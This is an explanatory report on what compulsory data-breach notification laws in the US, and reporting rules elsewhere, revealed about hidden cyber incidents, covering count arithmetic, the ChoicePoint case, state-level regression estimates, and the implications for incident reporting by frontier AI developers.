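# What compulsory breach notification revealed about hidden cyber incidents, and what it implies for AI developers

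## How a cyber incident becomes a public count

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people, and sometimes an authority, that it has exposed their personal data. California's law, in force from 2003, was the first in the United States. By 2023 all fifty states had one, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. That year the SEC adopted a separate rule requiring companies that file reports with it to disclose any cybersecurity incident important enough to matter to an investor.

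Under a voluntary regime, an organisation decides for itself whether to disclose a cyber incident. A compulsory regime legally requires it to report any incident that meets a stated definition. When a country or state moves from one regime to the other, the public count (the number of incidents that appear in a source anyone can read) may change. That change is evidence about what organisations had been keeping to themselves, but it is easy to misread because an incident goes through several steps before it is counted, and a new law can affect any of them.

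### Four levels of an iceberg

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) sorts data breaches into four levels of an iceberg. The lowest level holds breaches that the organisation never detected. Above it are breaches that the organisation detected but told nobody about. The third level holds breaches that the organisation disclosed to someone, such as its customers or the state's attorney general, but that never appeared in a public source. The tip, the only part above water, holds the publicly reported breaches. A breach moves from the lowest level to the tip through detection, notification and publication, and some breaches are left behind at each step.

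Nobody can count undetected breaches directly, and the evidence about them is thin. Bisogni and colleagues read the notification letters that attorneys general in four states had published for 2014 and coded the cause of each breach. In the sector they call retail and other business, they found 29 cases of unintended disclosure, such as a file sent to the wrong person, compared with the 51 expected if every sector had the same mix of causes. They found 133 hacking cases, against an expected 107. One possible explanation is that these firms notice break-ins but miss their own accidental disclosures. The figures would look the same if the firms noticed the disclosures but did not report them, or made fewer of them.

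An organisation that has detected a breach may stay silent partly because it has weighed the consequences. Silence saves the cost of letters, call centres, credit monitoring and lawyers, and avoids bad publicity while the secret holds, but it risks legal penalties and worse publicity if the story comes out later. Silence can also be lawful. In a 2017 tally, Bisogni and colleagues counted 39 states with a risk-of-harm exemption, which lets an organisation skip notice if it judges that the people affected are unlikely to come to harm. Detected but unreported breaches therefore include both concealed breaches and those that the law allowed organisations not to report, and an outsider cannot tell which are which.

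Notification does not make a breach public either. A letter to three hundred customers stays private unless someone passes it on, for example to a newspaper. In 2017, 22 states required organisations to notify the attorney general, but only seven published the notifications. Publication seems to have a large effect on the count. Letters published in California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont accounted for about 40% of the breaches recorded for 2014 by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that keeps a national list. Those four states had 14% of the country's firms and 15% of its population. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the duty to notify depends on where the affected people live. A company in Texas that exposes the data of Maryland residents writes to Maryland's attorney general, so the letters cover far more than the four states' own firms. Still,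 it is hard to explain the whole difference that way.

The Netherlands is a more extreme case of breaches being reported but not published. Its data protection authority received 2,300 breach reports in the first three months of 2017, about three times the number of breaches the Identity Theft Resource Center listed for the United States in all of 2014. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that many of the Dutch reports were precautionary, because an unpublished report poses little risk to a company's reputation.

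Even counts of publicly known breaches differ from list to list. For 2014, the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another non-profit group, listed 330, although both drew on government agencies and credible news media. The Center also grouped some small breaches into one entry. A public count therefore means little without the name of the list and its rule for what counts as one incident.

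Some breaches skip a step on the way to the public count. For example, a bank may spot the fraud, or a journalist may find the stolen data, before the organisation has told anyone. In a 2016 survey by Ablon and colleagues, which Bisogni and colleagues cite, 44% of consumers had learned of a breach from another source before the official notice arrived. Those consumers did eventually get a notice. If an organisation never sends one, the press can still report the breach, and the Identity Theft Resource Center would then list it.

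### The arithmetic of the count

Leaving those shortcuts aside, the four levels turn into a multiplication:

$$C = N \times p_{\text{detect}} \times p_{\text{notify}} \times p_{\text{publish}}$$

Here *C* is the public count and *N* is the number of incidents that meet a stated definition in a given population and period. The first probability is the share of those incidents that the organisation detects, the second is the share of detected incidents that it notifies to anybody, and the third is the share of notified incidents that reach a public source. The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each probability applies only to the incidents that got through the previous step.

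In an invented example with 1,000 incidents, organisations detect 600 (a probability of 0.6) and notify someone of 300 of those (0.5), and 150 of the 300 become public (0.5). Of the other 850, 400 are undetected, 300 are detected but not notified, and 150 are notified but not public.

The hidden share is the fraction of incidents meeting a stated definition that are missing from a given count, which is 85% in the example. The reporting rate is one minus the hidden share, or 15%. Both depend on the definition and the count, so two studies of the same industry can report quite different hidden shares while agreeing on all the facts. If the definition covers only incidents that the organisation detected, the public count is missing 450 out of 600 and the hidden share drops to 75%. If every notice goes to a regulator and the regulator's count is used instead, that count includes 300 of the 1,000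 incidents and the hidden share is 70%.

The count ratio is the count under a compulsory regime divided by the count under a voluntary one, for the same population and length of time. Researchers can observe this ratio when a law changes, whereas *N* is almost always unknown. If a law raises the probability of notification in the example from 0.5 to 0.8, the public count rises from 150 to 240, which is a count ratio of 1.6.

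A count ratio does not reveal the hidden share, but it does put a floor under it. If the number of incidents stays the same, the ratio of the two counts equals the ratio of the two reporting rates. The reporting rate under the compulsory regime cannot exceed 1, so the rate under the voluntary regime cannot exceed one divided by the count ratio, and therefore

$$\text{hidden share under the voluntary regime} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{\text{count ratio}}$$

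A count ratio of 1.6 gives a floor of 37.5%, but the true figure in the example is 85%. The floor can be this far below the true figure when the compulsory regime also misses most incidents.

Delays in notification cause a smaller problem. In the letters from 2014, notice came an average of 102 days after the breach and 44 days after its discovery. A count for a law's first year will therefore include some incidents from the year before and miss some that happened that year.

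### Why a higher count need not mean more incidents

The floor is valid only if *N* stays constant, which is not guaranteed. The table uses variations of the invented example to show how different causes can produce similar counts.

| What happens | Incidents | Detection | Notification | Publication | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Attacks increase, no new law | 1,600 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 |
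| A law compels more notice | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 240 |
| A law compels more notice and firms tighten security | 800 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 192 |
| An authority publishes every notice | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 300 |
| An authority publishes every notice and firms notify half as often | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 150 |

The last column alone does not show whether a count rose because there were more incidents or because a law required disclosure. In the fourth row, the count rises by 28% while the number of incidents falls by a fifth.

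There is reason to expect all four quantities to change. A law affects notification most directly, through its penalties and exemptions. An attorney general who starts posting notification letters online affects publication, but may also discourage some firms from sending them, which is the reverse of the Dutch pattern. Detection could rise or fall, because a company that must report may invest in better monitoring but also has a new reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

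The SEC expected that having to disclose incidents would lead some companies to spend more on security, making later attacks less likely and less damaging. Industry groups objected during the rulemaking that disclosure could attract other attackers or tip off the one already inside. The SEC narrowed the required detail in response and conceded that it could not quantify any added vulnerability. A law can also change *N*, the number of incidents, without changing how many events occur. When a state adds medical records to its definition of personal data, more events count as breaches.

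Breaches disclosed by US public companies rose from 28 in 2011 to 131 in 2020 and 188 in 2021, figures the SEC cites when describing a growing threat. The SEC also issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 on how existing rules could require companies to disclose cyber incidents, and it says disclosure became more frequent afterwards. Attacks very likely did increase, but the count alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from the guidance.

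### Two American duties

The state laws require an organisation to notify the people affected when their personal data is exposed. They usually define personal data narrowly, as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or a financial account number. Bisogni and colleagues counted 30 states with broader definitions in 2017, most often ones that added health information. The laws apply whether or not an organisation has shareholders, so they cover a family firm as well as a listed bank. They do not cover an attack that stops a factory or copies an unreleased design if it exposes no personal data. Many states also excuse an organisation that had encrypted the data.

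The SEC rule has a different trigger, materiality, which is the securities-law test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The company must disclose a material incident to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. An incident here is any unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them, so an attack that stops a factory can qualify even if no personal data is involved. Because the filing is public, notification is also publication, and the last probability in the formula is close to 1. The rule leaves out every incident that the company judges immaterial and every company that does not report to the SEC. In 2022 about 7,300 companies filed on the agency's domestic forms and 1,174 on its foreign ones. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public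 Company Agenda* (2026) puts the number of exchange-listed companies at about 4,700, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. The duty may not be permanent, since the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* include letters from 2025 on a request to rescind Item 1.05.

If an incident at a privately held company exposes nobody's personal data, it falls outside both the state laws and the SEC rule. Other reporting duties exist, but they do not necessarily add to the public count. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report incidents to a federal agency, but the government may release the contents of those reports only in anonymised form.

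Much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might fit that description. For example, a thief could copy a model's parameters without taking a single customer record. For cyber incidents, there are measured count ratios and some estimates of hidden shares, but there has been no comparable change in notification rules for AI developers. Whether the cyber figures can be applied to AI incidents depends on how closely the definitions, the recipients and the rules on publication match.

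## What happened to reported breaches as US states made notice compulsory

California's breach notification law took effect on 1 July 2003. It drew national attention in February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers, banks, police departments and others, wrote to about 35,000 Californians. Criminals using stolen identities had posed as small businesses, opened accounts with the company and bought names, addresses, Social Security numbers and, in some cases, credit reports. The case is unusually informative because the law required ChoicePoint to notify only some of the victims.

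### ChoicePoint inside and outside California

ChoicePoint's *Form 8-K* (2005), filed on 4 March, dates the discovery of the fraud to 27 September 2004. The first letters went out more than four months later. According to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005), the lead investigator had told it to wait until January. A Los Angeles Times column, *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, gives a conflicting account from a sheriff's officer, who said his department had told the company in November that it had to notify Californians.

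ChoicePoint said at first that it had no evidence the problem had spread beyond California, according to a report carried by AccessWDUN. By the end of the week, attorneys general from 38 states had demanded that the company warn victims in their states too, according to the Associated Press' *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal*. ChoicePoint then wrote to about 110,000 people outside California, which brought the total to about 145,000. So the 76% of known victims who lived where the law did not require notice got their letters only after a public outcry.

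ChoicePoint's marketing director told the Los Angeles Times that the company had notified everyone in California whose data the criminals might have seen, but had waited elsewhere until investigators confirmed that the criminals had obtained data on people across the country. Even if that is accurate, the company used a lower threshold for notice in the one state with a notification law.

ChoicePoint sent the 110,000 later letters under heavy pressure from officials, who knew about the fraud only because Californians had received letters, so that number doesn't measure what firms disclose voluntarily. An earlier fraud at the same company is a better guide to what happens without a law. The Los Angeles Times' *ChoicePoint Had Earlier Data Leak* describes a woman who opened an account under a false name in 2000 and sold the data she found. Federal officials arrested her and her brother in 2002.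 The pair had obtained data on at least 7,000 people, and the losses came to at least $1 million, but the case attracted no public attention until the newspaper reported it in March 2005. Authorities did not know whether ChoicePoint had told the victims. The week before that report, the company's chief executive had called the 2004 case the first of its kind (Los Angeles Times, 2005). The earlier fraud was apparently much smaller, so the absence of a law may not be the only reason it stayed obscure.

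The law's start date also limited the count. According to ChoicePoint's filing, the company searched its databases only for suspect access on or after 1 July 2003, when the California law took effect, so the 145,000 excludes anything it sold to criminals before then. The total later grew to more than 163,000, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *AG McKenna announces multistate settlement with ChoicePoint stemming from data breach*.

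### From one state to fifty

California was still the only state with a breach notification law in April 2005, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). Within days of ChoicePoint's disclosure, Georgia's legislature had a bill modelled on California's law. By the end of 2009, all but five states had passed one. Mississippi followed in 2010, Kentucky in 2014 and New Mexico in 2017. South Dakota and Alabama were last, enacting their laws on 21 March 2018 and a week later, according to *50 out of 50* by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. Alabama's law took effect on 1 June and South Dakota's on 1 July, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

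Although the states acted at different times, comparing the number of reported breaches in each state before and after its law is a weak way to measure the law's effect. As ChoicePoint shows, a breach affecting people in many states can become public everywhere once one state requires notice. By the time Alabama passed its law, other states' laws had for years been revealing the large national breaches that affected its residents. The later laws probably added mostly smaller, local breaches.

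### Two lists with no "before"

The two main public lists of breaches both start in 2005, when notice laws already existed. The Identity Theft Resource Center began counting breaches that year, according to Nextgov's *Fewer data breaches but more records exposed* (2009), and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has tracked them since the same year, according to its *Data Breach Report*. The table gives yearly totals from the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Multi-Year Data Breach Chart* (2019), with medical and health-care organisations separated from all others.

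| Year | All breaches | Medical and health care | All other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 157 | 16 | 141 |
| 2006 | 321 | 44 | 277 |
| 2007 | 446 | 63 | 383 |
| 2008 | 656 | 99 | 557 |
| 2009 | 498 | 70 | 428 |
| 2010 | 662 | 165 | 497 |
| 2011 | 421 | 102 | 319 |
| 2012 | 471 | 167 | 304 |
| 2013 | 614 | 271 | 343 |
| 2014 | 781 | 332 | 449 |
| 2015 | 779 | 275 | 504 |
| 2016 | 1,090 | 373 | 717 |
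| 2017 | 1,632 | 384 | 1,248 |
| 2018 | 1,251 | 367 | 884 |

The Center's total rose from 157 in 2005 to 656 in 2008, while many states were passing their laws. California's law was already in force in 2005, so 157 is not a count under a voluntary regime. The Center was also new to the work that year and presumably got better at finding breaches. For both reasons, the ratio of the two counts, 4.2, does not establish that at least 76% of breaches were hidden when notice was voluntary.

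The totals depended on which reports reached the people counting. In August 2010, the databreaches.net post *Break's over* noted that the year's figures still lacked reports from Maryland, a regular source. In a comment on its 2009 total, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Date breaches*, the Center said that no one could tell whether breaches were increasing or decreasing. It thought this would remain so until there was a single list with mandatory public reporting.

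The medical figures allow a somewhat better comparison. In 2010 the federal Department of Health and Human Services first published its list of health-care breaches, and the *ITRC 2010 Breach Report* (2011) credits mandatory reporting with raising the medical count. Medical breaches rose 136%, from 70 in 2009 to 165 in 2010, while breaches in all other sectors rose 16%. The totals fell in 2011, but the ratio of medical breaches to others barely changed. For every 100 breaches in other sectors, the Center listed 16 medical ones in 2009, 33 in 2010 and 32 in 2011. The reporting duty and the published list began close together, so the doubling can't be attributed to either one alone.

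Medical organisations also account for all the growth between 2008 and 2014. Their count rose by 233, while the count for everyone else fell by 108. Attacks on hospitals may well have increased, but the rise was confined to a sector that had acquired a new federal reporting system, so the total does not show that breaches were rising generally.

The Center's totals have been much higher in recent years. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a total of 3,322 for 2025, a record and 79% more than five years earlier. The Clearinghouse counted 3,317 breaches first reported in 2020, 3,935 in 2021 and 3,757 in 2022. The next table shows both sets of counts, starting with the 2014 figures that Bisogni and colleagues compared.

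| Year | Identity Theft Resource Center | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 783 | 330 |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 4,009 |
| 2024 | 3,152 | 4,184 |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 3,892 |

The two counts also moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2024, the Center's count fell slightly while the Clearinghouse's rose. From 2024 to 2025, the Center's rose by 5% and the Clearinghouse's fell by 7%. Later corrections are far too small to explain this. The Identity Theft Resource Center's count for 2024 was 3,158 in its *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), 3,155 in its *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025), and 3,152 the following January.

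A more likely explanation is that the lists draw on different sources, which change over time. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *500 Million Sensitive Records Breached Since 2005* (2010), the group's director called its list "only a sampling", mostly of breaches that had attracted media attention. The group now compiles the list from notices published by state attorneys general and the federal health department, and groups notices about the same breach into one event. This new method probably explains much of the apparent twelvefold increase since 2014. The list also loses a source when a state stops publishing notices. Maryland and Wisconsin published none in 2025, which may explain part of that year's fall.

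### Whether breaches became more frequent

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade of the Clearinghouse's data, contrary to common belief. They fitted Bayesian generalised linear models, a type of regression that estimates a trend along with a range of plausible values for it. Breach sizes followed a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. The number of breaches per day followed a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more clustering than independent events at a steady rate would produce. With distributions like these, a record-breaking breach or a bad month can occur without any change in the underlying process, and the models allowed for this.

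That decade began in 2005, so it covers nearly the whole spread of the state laws. If each new law had exposed many hidden breaches, the frequency should have risen. Perhaps the laws also prevented some breaches, and the two effects cancelled out. Or perhaps the Clearinghouse, which then relied heavily on the media, never heard about most of the extra notices. The second explanation is plausible because the Clearinghouse's list for 2014 was less than half as long as the Center's, but the models can't show which explanation is correct.

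Avanzi, Tan, Taylor and Wong reached a similar conclusion for the years before 2020 from better data. Their study, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, used notices filed with attorneys general in eight states, including California, Indiana and Washington. The law requires these notices, so they don't depend on what journalists choose to cover, and many give the date of the breach. After adjusting for late reports, the researchers found that the frequency of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose. The Center's total, by contrast, more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, though some of that jump may have come from changes in what the Center could find.

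### Whether the duty changed behaviour

The count of reported breaches can't show whether compulsory notices reduce breaches, because it can rise under a new law even while breaches fall. The Center still concluded from its count, in its report on 2024, that if the notices are supposed to reduce breaches, "they are not having the intended effect". A fair test needs an outcome that does not depend on organisations choosing to report.

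*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used state-level data on identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, a period that began before most states had a law. Because states adopted laws at different times, the researchers compared changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted one with changes over the same period in states that had not. This comparison controls for fixed differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

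Two weaknesses in the comparison would make the estimate smaller than the true effect. A notification letter may lead someone to discover and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unreported, which would offset part of any fall in reported thefts. Letters also reach people in states without a law, as they did in the ChoicePoint case, and this narrows the gap between the two groups of states. Other differences between the states could bias the estimate in either direction, because states that legislated early may have been taking other steps against identity theft or responding to a problem that was already getting worse.

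Identity theft can fall even if the number of breaches does not. *Information availability and data breaches* (Bisogni, 2020) describes two ways the laws could work: by giving organisations a reason to prevent breaches, and by letting the people affected limit the damage, for instance by watching their accounts. Only prevention reduces *N*, the number of incidents. If *N* did fall, the count ratio would understate how much more likely organisations had become to report. The 6.1% estimate combines both effects, so it can't be used to correct a breach count.

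### Why recent years look too low

Avanzi and colleagues also found that the time between a breach and its report grew after 2017. In California, among breaches affecting more than 500 residents, it took two quarters for 65% of those from early 2012 to be reported, and three quarters for the same share of those from late 2021. These percentages exclude breaches that organisations never report. Small breaches were reported faster, with about 90% of those affecting fewer than 250 people reported within a year, while larger ones took up to 18 months to reach a similar level.

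The Clearinghouse's figures show how this affects a count by date of occurrence. In 2025 it recorded 1,092 breaches known to have happened that year, 1,041 that had happened in 2024, and another 1,872 with no known date. At most 188 of all the breaches it recorded in 2025 had first come to light in an earlier year, so a count of 2024's breaches made at the end of 2024 would have missed at least 853 of the 1,041. A count of 2025's breaches made at the end of 2025 would likewise be far too low, and it would rise for at least another year even if there were no new attacks.

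Actuaries usually correct for this with the chain-ladder method, which scales up an incomplete count according to how quickly past reports arrived. Suppose, in an invented example, that organisations will eventually report 1,000 breaches from a given quarter. If 65% of reports used to arrive within two quarters, an analyst who has 650 reports at that point divides by 0.65 and correctly estimates 1,000. If reporting has since slowed and only 500 have arrived, the same calculation gives 769. That estimate is 231 too low, and the analyst may think that breaches are declining. Avanzi and colleagues warn against the basic version of the method for this reason.

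This problem affects both public lists less because they generally assign a breach to the year it came to light, so a delay moves the breach to a later year rather than removing it. Growing delays still lower the count, since some notices that would have arrived in December arrive the following spring. Comparisons of the years just before and after a new law have to allow for this, particularly if the law itself speeds up reporting.

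### Notices that leave out the cause

The number of notices has stayed high, but a smaller share of them explain how the attack happened. About 100% did in 2019 and earlier, according to an Identity Theft Resource Center release. The share was 55% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 24%, the lowest rate the center had recorded, according to its report *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

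The Clearinghouse likewise found that, of the letters it had for 1,647 breaches in 2025, only 17% named a specific method such as ransomware or phishing. Most used phrases like "suspicious activity". Several of the states that receive the most notices, including Texas and Massachusetts, publish only summary tables, not the letters. The Clearinghouse classed the method as unknown for half of the 2025 breaches it recorded. An apparent rise or fall in one type of attack may therefore reflect only a change in what organisations chose to put in their letters.

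## Which legal provisions bring breaches into view

National totals mix the effect of notification laws with everything else that changes from year to year. Comparing states over the same period avoids much of this problem. By 2014 nearly every state had a law, but the laws differed in whom a company had to tell and when it could stay silent, and only a few attorneys general published companies' notification letters online. Bisogni and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much each provision raises or lowers the number of publicly known breaches.

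They left out Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota, which had no notification law at the time. Their results therefore compare stricter compulsory regimes with weaker ones and do not measure the effect of moving from a voluntary regime to a compulsory one.

### Comparing states in 2014 and 2015

The data are 1,502 breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center listed for those two years. Medical organisations accounted for 590 of them and "retail and other business" for 561. The rest were in government (137), education (108) and finance (106). Bisogni and colleagues counted the breaches by state, sector and year, which gave them 478 counts.

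California has more breaches than Vermont partly because it has far more firms. To remove this difference, the model uses the number of firms in each state and sector as an offset, which means that it expects twice as many breaches where there are twice as many firms. In simplified form:

$$\text{expected count} = \text{firms} \times \text{sector rate} \times e^{b_1 x_1} \times e^{b_2 x_2} \times \cdots$$

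Each *x* is 1 if the state's law contains a given provision and 0 otherwise. A negative binomial regression, which allows for the clustering typical of breach counts, estimates the values of *b* that fit best. The incident rate ratio, $e^{b}$, is the factor by which the count is multiplied when a state has the provision and everything else in the model stays the same. A ratio of 1.43 means that for every 100 breaches that become public in a state without the provision, 143 become public in an otherwise identical state that has it, while a ratio of 0.79 means that 79 do.

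| Provision | Incident rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | 1.43 | 1.07–1.93 |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | 1.05 | 0.86–1.28 |
| Credit agencies receive notice | 1.34 | 1.11–1.61 |
| Risk-of-harm exemption | 0.79 | 0.65–0.97 |
| Cap on penalties | 0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |
| Consumers can sue over a missing notice | 1.13 | 0.94–1.35 |

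The intervals for penalty caps and private lawsuits both include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect from either. Bisogni and colleagues infer that companies worry more about their reputation than about the legal consequences of staying silent. The intervals are too wide to settle this, because they are also compatible with a penalty cap lowering the count by 20% or a right to sue raising it by 35%.

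### Telling an authority and publishing the notice

The baseline for the attorney general ratios is states where companies do not have to notify that official. When the attorney general received notices but did not publish them, the public count was about 5% higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. When the attorney general published them, it was 43% higher. This is expected under the four-level model, since an unpublished letter adds nothing to a public list. The exact gap is uncertain, though, because the two intervals overlap and only four states were publishing letters in 2014.

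Publication can also reveal more about each breach. Bisogni read 445 notification letters from 2014 and found that none of those sent to consumers gave the number of people affected, although the companies' letters to attorneys general often did.

Where nobody publishes the notices, a large breach is much more likely than a small one to become known, because more people receive a letter that they could pass to a journalist. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so, a breach with 300 recipients would have a 6% chance of becoming public, and one with 6,000 would have a 70% chance. Some letters probably lower the odds further by playing down the breach. Bisogni classed 103 of the 445 letters this way, including 29 that a reader could easily mistake for junk mail.

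The sizes of the reported breaches fit this explanation. In states where companies had to notify neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, the median public breach involved 2,929 records. In states where only the attorney general received notices, and did not publish them, the median was 6,000. The medians were lowest in the states that published the notices. These figures cover only the 55% of breaches for which the Center knew the number of records. The published letters that gave a number came from New Hampshire and Maryland. Their median was six affected residents of the state, and few breaches that small would reach a newspaper.

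The Dutch reports showed that a regulator can receive many notices that never appear on a public list. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force from 2018, requires organisations to report breaches to a national authority, which need not publish them. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) found that reports to Ireland's authority roughly doubled from the year before the regulation to the year after. Confidential reports of AI incidents could likewise increase without the public learning of them.

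The effect of notifying credit agencies is harder to explain. Bisogni and colleagues suggest that the agencies may pass the news on, or that a second warning may prompt more consumers to contact the media. A company might also be less willing to hide a breach if that meant misleading other firms as well as its customers. But the duty applies only above a threshold of 1,000 to 10,000 people, depending on the state, so a company need not tell the agencies about a breach affecting 300. Part of the effect may arise because states with this provision are also stricter in ways the model leaves out.

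### What the risk-of-harm exemption removes

States with a risk-of-harm exemption had 21% fewer public breaches than otherwise similar states without one. Bisogni and colleagues conclude that companies use the exemption for about one breach in five. That estimate assumes that exempted breaches would otherwise have become public as often as any others. But companies are more likely to judge small breaches harmless, and small breaches reach the public lists less often. Companies may therefore be using the exemption for more than a fifth of the breaches they detect.

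The 21% is also an average across very different sectors. An alternative version of the model estimates the effect for each sector separately, and its coefficients give these ratios:

| Sector | Ratio for the risk-of-harm exemption |
|---|---|
| Retail and other business | 0.51 |
| Finance | 0.78 |
| Education | 0.92 |
| Medical | 0.93 |
| Government | 1.37 |

In retail and other business, the exemption roughly halves the count, while in medicine and education it makes little difference. The figure for government is probably noise, since it implies that allowing organisations to stay silent leads to more public breaches. This version fits slightly worse than the main model after a penalty for its extra terms, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Federal rules already require hospitals and banks to deal with breaches in particular ways, and 43 states excused organisations that complied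 with such rules, so a state's own exemption changes little for them. Many retailers have no comparable federal duty, so the exemption can release them from the only duty they have.

### From the weakest law to the strictest

Suppose a state has a risk-of-harm exemption and requires no notice to the attorney general or the credit agencies. It then abolishes the exemption, requires notice to both, and publishes the letters. Because the model is multiplicative, the combined effect is

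$$\frac{1.43 \times 1.34}{0.79} \approx 2.4$$

Dividing by 0.79 accounts for the removal of the exemption. For every 100 breaches that became public under the weaker law, about 240 would under the stricter one, so almost 60% of those 240 stay hidden under the weaker law. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the combined ratio runs from about 1.6 to 3.6.

The national effect would be smaller because most states already had at least one of the stricter provisions. Bisogni and colleagues project that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had adopted the strictest combination. The Center recorded 781, a difference of 483 breaches, or 38% of the projected total. The paper's text overstates this difference as "more than 500".

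Notice to credit agencies and publication of the letters account for most of the projected increase, adding about 46% to the observed count. Abolishing the exemption adds about 17%. If every state had the exemption and the two notification provisions, the projected total would be 1,005 instead of 1,264.

Companies either lawfully kept these 483 missing breaches quiet or disclosed them to someone without the news reaching a public list. The projection leaves out breaches that nobody detected and those that companies would conceal illegally even under the strictest law, so any estimate of the full hidden share has to account for them separately.

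### How far the estimates depend on the model

The Center assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, even if another state's law compelled the notice. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) notes that big firms have customers in virtually every state. If an Ohio retailer exposes Californians' data, California's attorney general publishes the notice and the Center counts the breach under Ohio. This makes states that publish nothing look more open than they are, so the ratio of 1.43 probably understates the effect of publication on purely local breaches. The national projection, however, could be too high, because publication in Ohio would add nothing to the record of a breach that California had already revealed.

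To test this, Bisogni and colleagues reran the model without finance, and then also without retail and other business, since those sectors contain the most firms that operate in several states. They also tested the main model's assumption that firms in the same sector face the same risk of a breach in every state, by adding state characteristics one at a time. The table converts their coefficients into ratios, and the last column combines the three provisions as before.

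| Version of the model | Attorney general publishes | Credit agencies receive notice | Risk-of-harm exemption | Strictest versus weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.43 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Without finance | 1.34 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Without finance, retail and other business | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Adding household income | 1.14 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Adding internet crime | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
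| Adding population | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Adding firms per person | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.79 | 2.4 |

The exemption's ratio rises to 1.02, which is no effect, when the analysis includes only medical, educational and government organisations. This matches the separate estimates by sector and means the 21% should not be applied to organisations that already have a federal reporting duty. Bisogni and colleagues describe the results as robust because the effects keep their direction, but that is not quite true of the exemption.

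When the model includes household income, the ratio for publication falls to 1.14 and is no longer statistically significant. Bisogni and colleagues say that the extra controls improve the model little, but this version has the best score of all those fitted to the full data on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and this version scores 1,616 against 1,627 for the main model, a gap that analysts usually treat as strong evidence for the better-scoring model. Richer states may have more breaches because their residents are more attractive targets, or their companies may be better at detecting breaches. Only four states published letters, and two of them, Maryland and New Hampshire, are among the richest, so it is hard to separate the effect of publication from that of income.

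Publication must have some effect, because letters from those four states supplied about 40% of the Center's list for 2014, but the 43% figure is much less certain. The ratio for credit agencies is the most stable of the three, between 1.24 and 1.36 in every version in the table, though nobody has a good explanation for it.

### Why retail reports so few breaches

Sector mattered more than any legal provision. Public breaches per firm were about 2 times as high in government as in retail and other business, 4 times as high in finance, 9 times in medicine and 12 times in education. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that retail firms fail to detect many of their breaches. Their main evidence is that few of the sector's notification letters report accidental disclosures.

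There are other explanations. The model counts a corner shop and a hospital as one firm each, although the hospital holds far more personal data. Criminals may also find retail data less valuable, and breaches at small shops may be too minor to attract attention.

The time between a breach and its notice doesn't show that retail is unusually slow. In the 2014 letters, notice of a hack took 71% longer than notice of an accidental disclosure, and notice of a breach by an insider took about five times as long. Financial firms took about half as long as government bodies, and retail firms did not differ significantly from government bodies. Poor detection in retail remains a reasonable guess, but these figures cover only breaches that organisations eventually found, so they can't show how many retailers missed.

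### Estimates from a longer period

Bisogni's dissertation reprints the 2017 ratios and projection unchanged. The later study by Bisogni and Asghari is the more useful check, and covers 8,171 breaches across all 50 states from 2005 to 2017. Over that period many states passed a law and several attorneys general began to publish letters, so the researchers could observe changes within a state as well as differences between states.

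The first analysis compared states that had adopted a law with states that had not, as Romanosky and colleagues had done for identity theft. The result was almost useless because it was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in reported breaches to a rise of about a half. The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law, and the data did not support this.

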